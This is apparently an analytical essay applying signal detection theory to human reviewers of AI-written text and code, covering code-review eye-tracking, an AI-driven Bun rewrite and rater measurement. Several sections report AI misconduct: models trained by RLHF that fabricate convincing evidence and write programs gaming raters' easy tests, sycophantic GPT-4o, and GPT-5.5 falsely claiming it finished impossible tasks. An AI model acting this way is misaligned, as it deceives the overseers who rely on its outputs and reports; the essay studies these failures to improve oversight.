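Reviewers can look straight at a mistake and still miss it. *Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis* (2025) compared where students looked when they correctly identified a faulty line and when they picked the wrong one. It detected a difference in two of the three exercises. Where students looked was therefore related to success in those two, but looking near the fault wasn't enough to identify it.

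In the pedestrian models, the noise comes from the eye's limited resolution, which an optician can measure without watching the person cross a road. Wang and colleagues fitted the noise to people's crossings instead, but an eye test could check their estimate. In these models, the errors also vary from one reading to the next, so more readings help.

A reader who doesn't understand a line of code, by contrast, may reread it ten times and reach the same wrong conclusion each time. In the formula for repeated looks, all of the noise then repeats, so extra time doesn't help unless the reader uses it to look something up. In that case they would be learning rather than averaging out noise.

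Using AI can also weaken understanding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired their ability to read and debug code. A reviewer's d′ measured this year may therefore no longer hold after the reviewer has relied on AI tools for another year.

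Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to explain its design and behaviour without AI help. If they couldn't, development would pause until they could. The proposal is meant as a safeguard, but it could also provide an equivalent of the eye test, which is missing for reviewers of text and code. The auditors' grades would measure a reviewer's understanding separately from the errors that a theory has to predict.

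### One number or eight

A pedestrian deciding whether to cross needs to know little more than how long the next car will take to arrive. Raters have no comparable number, even for questions that have a correct answer.

*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) divided the quality of AI answers about climate change into eight parts, with 30 issues to look for. Four parts concerned presentation: style, clarity, correct language and tone. The other four were accuracy, specificity, completeness and how well the answer conveyed uncertainty. In one comparison, GPT-4 scored 4.33 for style and 4.34 for clarity but only 2.72 for completeness. When the prompt described the criteria, completeness rose to 2.97 and accuracy rose from 3.77 to 3.92, while style fell to 4.10.

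Whether those answers got better depends on how much a reader cares about each part. Bulian and colleagues deliberately did not combine the scores, but a rater with one approve button has to combine them. Signal detection theory can handle this with a separate d′ for each kind of flaw, but then a forecaster needs eight d′ values and the weight that raters give to each kind.

Time pressure is unlikely to reduce all eight equally. Raters can often judge style from a couple of sentences, but to be sure that an answer is incomplete, they have to read all of it and know what it should have included. Hurried raters might therefore keep most of their sensitivity to bad style but lose most of their sensitivity to omissions. Checking accuracy can also require outside sources. Bulian and colleagues advised their raters against extensive research and instead gave them AI-written critiques with quotations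 from Wikipedia, which helped the raters notice more problems.

### Practice without feedback

Bounded optimality depends on practice. Wang and colleagues' simulated pedestrian received a reward or penalty after every crossing. Real pedestrians have far fewer collisions to learn from, but they cross roads for years and can see each time whether the car arrived sooner than they expected.

A rater who approves a flawed answer usually hears nothing more about it. The bug may surface months later in someone else's work, or the false claim may enter the training data. A rater who flags a sound program is more likely to hear about it, since the author has a reason to object. This uneven feedback could lead raters to adopt a stricter criterion, requiring more evidence before they flag a flaw, because most of the corrections they received would be for flagging too much. No study seems to have tested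 this.

Without feedback, raters also can't learn where to look. Most of Fregnan and colleagues' reviewers did not think that file position had mattered, and many of Khojah and colleagues' participants described reading thoroughly when their eye movements did not show it. People who misjudge how they read will struggle to adjust it. A forecaster who assumes that raters divide their time optimally will probably predict too few errors, unless the developer regularly shows raters the flaws they have missed.

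### Evidence that a programmer can make

A pedestrian can only watch the car, but a programmer can run the code, which produces evidence that no amount of reading would. The noise model describes this evidence badly. A test that triggers a flaw normally fails every time, and one that doesn't will pass every time, so repeating it adds almost nothing. The value of testing depends on how much of the program's behaviour the tests exercise, which is another kind of coverage.

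One very large rewrite shows how far programmers can now depend on such evidence. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular set of tools for running JavaScript programs, and works for Anthropic, which owns it. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, according to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Over 11 days in May 2026, one engineer supervised as many as about 64 simultaneous copies of Anthropic's model Claude as they translated it into another language, Rust. At their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the final change added just over a million lines.

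At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read a million lines. Reading ten hours a day for all 11 days would cover 55,000 lines, or about 5%, and Sumner had other work to do. Sumner read "a lot of the code" next to the original but relied heavily on tests and on other copies of Claude. Two of these copies reviewed every line, and their only job was to find reasons the code was wrong. Bun's existing tests made more than a million checks, and the new version had to pass them all before Sumner accepted it.

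Nineteen known faults still got through, and they illustrate both ways of missing a flaw. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For instance, a Zig command that checks the result of an action always carries out that action, while the similar Rust command skips the action in the version that users receive. The two lines match closely, so only a reader who knew about the difference could have caught it.

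Another fault took no special knowledge to spot. The translation had left in a temporary value, which a comment described as a stand-in, and this cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. A person who read that comment would probably have asked about it. The tests evidently never used enough files to reach the limit, though real projects did.

Nobody can calculate a miss rate from the 19, because they are only the faults that someone has noticed. But low coverage is less of a problem for Sumner's way of working than it might seem, because when Claude kept making the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed the instructions rather than correcting each line. Bun had 1,448 Zig files. Someone who read a random 5% of the translated files would have about a 97% chance of seeing a mistake that affected one file in twenty, a 51% chance if it affected one in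 a hundred, and a 5% chance if it affected a single file.

In other projects, people may not read many AI-written changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents had no recorded review, another 23% were reviewed only by AI agents, and people visibly took part in 16%. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of those by people. Bodkin and colleagues found that human comments per line of code had fallen in leading open-source AI projects. A reviewer can read code without leaving a comment, so these figures may overstate how much code goes unread, but a reviewer's sensitivity is irrelevant to code that nobody opens.

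### Adding a chance of not having looked

Defenders of signal detection theory don't have to deny any of this. Mixture versions of the theory, which psychologists have used for memory tests where people may have paid no attention to some of the items, add one more number. With probability g the rater looked at the flaw, and with probability 1 − g they judged the output as if it were sound. Then

hit rate = g × Φ(d′ − k) + (1 − g) × Φ(−k)

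false-alarm rate = Φ(−k)

where k is the criterion. When g is 1 this is the textbook theory. When d′ is very large it becomes the coverage model, with its straight ROC line.

The extra number can account for Fregnan and colleagues' results, which neither model explains well alone. Suppose that all the reviewers examined the first file, so that the 61% who found the discount error there and the 52% who found the missing command show how recognisable each defect was. If 70% of reviewers examined the last file, about 42% should have found the discount error there and 36% the missing command. In fact 36% and 43% did, and with groups of 50 and 56 both differences are within chance. The 70% comes from these same results, so this is a fit rather than a prediction. The last file was on screen for 71% as long as the first, which gives the 70% some support, but the match may be a coincidence because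 time on screen doesn't measure how many reviewers examined the file.

With three unknowns, the mixture version can fit a single pair of rates in endless ways. To predict anything, researchers need to measure g separately. They could first give raters short outputs with enough time to read everything, which would provide d′ and the criterion. Then they could record how much of a longer output raters get through under each time limit, using an eye tracker or just the scrolling on the screen. Suppose raters catch 77% of flaws in the short outputs and wrongly flag 23% of sound ones. If their false alarms stay at 23%, the theory predicts this for longer outputs:

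| Share of the output read | Flaws caught | d′ if a researcher ignores coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 77% | 1.50 |
| Half | 50% | 0.75 |
| One quarter | 36% | 0.40 |

A researcher who ignored coverage would think that sensitivity falls almost in proportion to reading time, much faster than the square root of reading time. Longer outputs also give raters more places to suspect an error that isn't there, so false alarms might rise with length, and researchers would have to allow for that.

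The mixture version also predicts which flaws raters will miss. If they read from the top, a shorter time limit should make them miss more of the later flaws but leave early ones as easy to catch as before. Changing the order of the material should then change which flaws are found, even with the same raters and time limit. Some evidence suggests that order can help. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes an evaluation in which 29 expert reviewers wrote 23% more comments, and were somewhat better at picking out the files that needed attention, when software put those files first.

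The hardest number to forecast is g under a time limit that nobody has tried. Raters with half the time might read half as much, or they might skim the whole output twice as fast. Skimming would leave g almost unchanged and lower d′, so raters would miss subtle flaws throughout the output rather than every flaw near the end. The students with 20-line programs skimmed first, while Fregnan and colleagues' reviewers spent less time on the last file, so length probably affects how people read. A short trial that recorded only how people read under the new limit could show whether they skim or stop early, and researchers could then predict the errors before checking any judgments.

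## What happens when the outputs are trained to win approval

Raters' mistakes affect what they see next, because RLHF adjusts a language model until its answers score well with a learned imitation of the raters. If raters tend to believe answers that quote statistics, the language model will quote more of them, real or not. Systematic errors like this one affect training far more than random errors do. A model of raters' errors may therefore stop fitting as the answers change, whereas a model of pedestrians' errors that fits last year's crossings should still fit this year's, because carmakers don't adjust their cars to look slower than they are.

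### Raters before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). This early result comes from models with seven billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to questions about long passages. Each answer consisted of one of two options and an argument for it, and raters had three minutes to decide whether it was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

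Wen and colleagues knew which outputs were wrong because several people without a time limit had settled the right answer to each question, and a program had to pass an average of 34 tests to count as correct. For the questions, they ran RLHF twice, once with a reward model specific to that task and once with a general one trained on users' comparisons of chatbots.

| Task | Change in approval | Raters' overall error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
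| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives misses, counted only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three cases, but the accuracy of the outputs barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

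The raters tried as hard after the training as before. Those judging answers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the passages that the answers were about averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which takes a quarter of an hour to read, so the raters judging answers probably relied heavily on the argument they were shown.

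Those arguments were more persuasive after RLHF. The earlier model also made up evidence, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched from supporting one option to supporting the other. After RLHF, the made-up evidence was more convincing, the arguments consistently supported one option, and the fallacies were subtler.

The later programs had fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first. Their logic was also harder to follow, so raters gave up trying and relied on tests they wrote themselves, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, a program that passed only 27% of the full set of tests passed every test the rater wrote, while an earlier program that passed 58% failed the rater's first test.

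In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues imitated this habit by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests, and RLHF then produced programs that passed easy tests. Someone who knew the raters' habit could have predicted this kind of failure, but not how far the miss rate would rise.

### Whether the outputs or the criterion moved

Signal detection theory can convert the rise in misses into a distance. With the task-specific reward model, the miss rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, or from −0.23 to 0.39 in z-scores. If the raters' criterion stayed the same, wrong answers moved 0.62 standard deviations towards looking correct. The same calculation gives 0.61 for the general reward model and 0.48 for programs.

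These figures would be identical if the wrong outputs looked the same as before and the raters had simply started to demand more evidence before flagging anything. A stricter criterion, though, would also have made raters approve more of the correct outputs. Wen and colleagues don't report that rate, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. If C is the share of outputs that are correct, a the share of correct outputs that raters approve and m the share of wrong ones they approve, then

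approval rate = C × a + (1 − C) × m

error rate = C × (1 − a) + (1 − C) × m

Subtracting the second line from the first removes m and leaves C × (2a − 1). About half the answers and 35% of the programs were correct, with little change during training. Taking the published miss rates as the starting values of m gives these estimates:

| Task | Correct outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | d′ |
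| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 55% → 46% | 41% → 63% | 0.36 → −0.43 |
| Questions, general reward model | 65% → 67% | 47% → 64% | 0.46 → 0.09 |
| Programs | 66% → 65% | 30% → 52% | 0.94 → 0.35 |

Sensitivity fell in all three cases. With the task-specific reward model it became negative, which means that wrong answers looked better to raters than right ones. A stricter criterion for flagging errors can't explain this pattern. If it had caused the whole rise in misses on programs, approval of correct programs would have climbed to about 84%, but approval didn't change.

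The estimates are rough because they come from 250 questions per task and approximate values of C. The final miss rates also differ slightly from the published ones, which cover only the items both versions got wrong. But the changes in approval depend very little on the starting values, and in every case approval of wrong outputs rose far more than approval of correct ones.

Under the square-root rule, cutting the programmers' time to a seventh would have reduced their sensitivity by as much, but they actually took slightly longer. Assuming that d′ and the criterion stayed at the values measured on the earlier programs, we would have predicted that raters would approve 30% of the wrong programs used to compare the two versions, but they approved 48%.

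### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup caused much of this. The code cut the passages so short that they no longer contained the answers to 86–88% of the questions, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward model never saw the passage. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting models chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

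They then gave the full passages to a newer language model and the general reward model, and had the language model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say such cuts are common in RLHF software, and that real raters in a hurry can't check long sources either, so a reward model without the passage is a fair imitation of them.

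Raters' lack of time partly justifies showing the reward model so little of the passage, though a rater with three minutes might read a fifth of it and would catch some invented quotations, whereas the reward model could catch none. It doesn't explain why the language model, which wrote the answers, also saw so little. A model that can raise its score by being right has less to gain from merely sounding right, and this one had limited means of being right. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes errors harder to see.

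Wen and colleagues' own comparison supports the same conclusion. When they trained on true correctness instead of simulated approval, the outputs improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less.

The critique does not affect the finding that human raters approved many more wrong outputs after the model's training, which is enough to show that a d′ from one version of a model may not apply to the next. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they only partly checked the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short. They said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect on that task. No published study appears to have repeated the before-and-after comparison with human raters on a newer model.

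The same pressure has affected commercial products. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. People noticed the flattery in that case. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in practice, and doubt only how far this applies to feedback from paid annotators.

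### Flaws that survive approval

In May 2026 Bowkis and colleagues made a general version of the argument, about AI systems that do safety research. They argue that training a system for human approval concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

This can happen even if no single flaw becomes harder to see. Suppose a model's outputs contain 100 flaws, 50 of them obvious (d′ = 2.5) and 50 subtle (d′ = 0.5), and raters flag anything above 0.75. They miss 4% of the obvious flaws and 60% of the subtle ones, or 32 in all. If training then removes every flaw the raters caught, and new outputs contain the other 32, 2 are obvious and 30 are subtle. Raters miss 18 of these, or 56%.

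The outputs have become much better, because the number of undetected flaws has fallen from 32 to 18. But a researcher who assumed a single d′ would conclude that flaws had moved 0.63 standard deviations towards looking sound, about as far as the wrong answers moved in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A higher miss rate means more undetected flaws only if the number of flaws hasn't fallen enough to make up for it. It hadn't fallen enough in Wen and colleagues' experiment. By the estimates above, the wrong programs that raters approved rose from about 19 in every 100 programs to 34.

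Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers would not think to look for them. For instance, a system might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The researchers accept that people can still catch many current errors fairly easily. In 29% of samples on impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished, which anyone who ran the code would discover. They worry, though, about tasks where reviewers cannot check the output by running it.

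### Measuring the raters again

Supporters of signal detection theory can reply that developers could re-estimate d′ and the criterion each time they train a new version, by showing raters a mix of sound outputs and outputs with known flaws.

Paying for raters' time would not make this prohibitively expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40%, a developer needs about 350 flawed outputs in each measurement. If the outputs are programs that take nine minutes each to rate, and the developer includes as many sound ones, each measurement takes about 105 hours of rating. Wen and colleagues' whole human study took 150 hours. At the most they paid, $9 per program, each measurement would cost about $6,300.

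Finding out which outputs are flawed can cost far more. Wen and colleagues chose tasks for which other people had already written the tests or established the answers, but a developer with a new kind of output has to pay experts to check it without a time limit. For the safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues have in mind, even the experts may be wrong.

Deliberately planting flaws avoids some of this work, but the planted flaws still need checking. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had an AI system score teaching videos, then changed 34 of its scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Twelve experts, who knew only that the system could be wrong, rated how much they agreed with each score. Dong and colleagues had to discard eight of the altered scores because the experts' consensus was unclear or spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. On the remaining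 26, the area under the ROC curve was 0.77, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.0.

The result also depends on which flaws the tester plants. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test without omissions would have made the reviewers look better. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), too, nearly every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Both tests used AI reviewers, but a human rater's d′ presumably also depends on the choice of flaws.

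Training makes this problem worse over time. If a developer plants the kinds of mistakes last year's model made, raters may do well on the test while missing the mistakes this year's model makes. The current model's own errors are a better sample, but the test can include only those that somebody has found, which are likely to be the easier ones to spot. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise that could help, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. The developer could then plant errors like the ones the second team missed.

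### Help for raters

A developer could also try to raise raters' sensitivity as fast as training lowers it. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), McAleese and colleagues found in 2024 that AI critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did, including some in training data that raters had called flawless. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

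Some aids also save time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court filings who had an AI assistant with citations made 47–62% fewer errors on three of the requirements they checked, and generally worked faster. They raised fewer false alarms without missing more, so their sensitivity improved rather than only their criterion shifting. However, the filings were not outputs trained to win the reviewers' approval.

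The most detailed test on AI outputs comes from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI checker correctly judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, but only 60.5% of the 280 on which it was least confident. Jain and colleagues gave those 280 sentences to people, either with one of nine displays of the checker's work or with no help.

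Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw only the checker's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, and this was the only display that clearly helped. Compared with unaided raters, they did better when the checker's verdict was correct and no worse when it was wrong. Most displays that showed the verdict with the checker's reasoning or confidence led raters to repeat the checker's mistakes.

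With nine displays, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five, so the advantage of showing only evidence is uncertain. Jain and colleagues later tested the displays again with raters from the same pool, who had gained more practice. Showing only evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made raters less accurate than they were without help.

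Developers also can't yet rely on software to warn raters which outputs are deceptive. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than guessing on the model Wen's team had trained with RLHF. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open-source models. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, these detectors did barely better than models that had only been instructed to look for lies.

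Raters can also change, sometimes for the better. Between the first and last waves of Jain and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of unaided raters on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. If their criterion was neutral, d′ rose from 1.36 to 1.88, a factor of 1.39. Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to practice, but raters also slowed down, from 25.2 ratings an hour to 13.0. They therefore spent 1.94 times as long on each sentence, and the square-root rule predicts that this would also raise d′ by a factor of 1.39. The match may be a coincidence, because the 13.0 figure is an average that includes groups with AI help, and the extra time was not randomly assigned.
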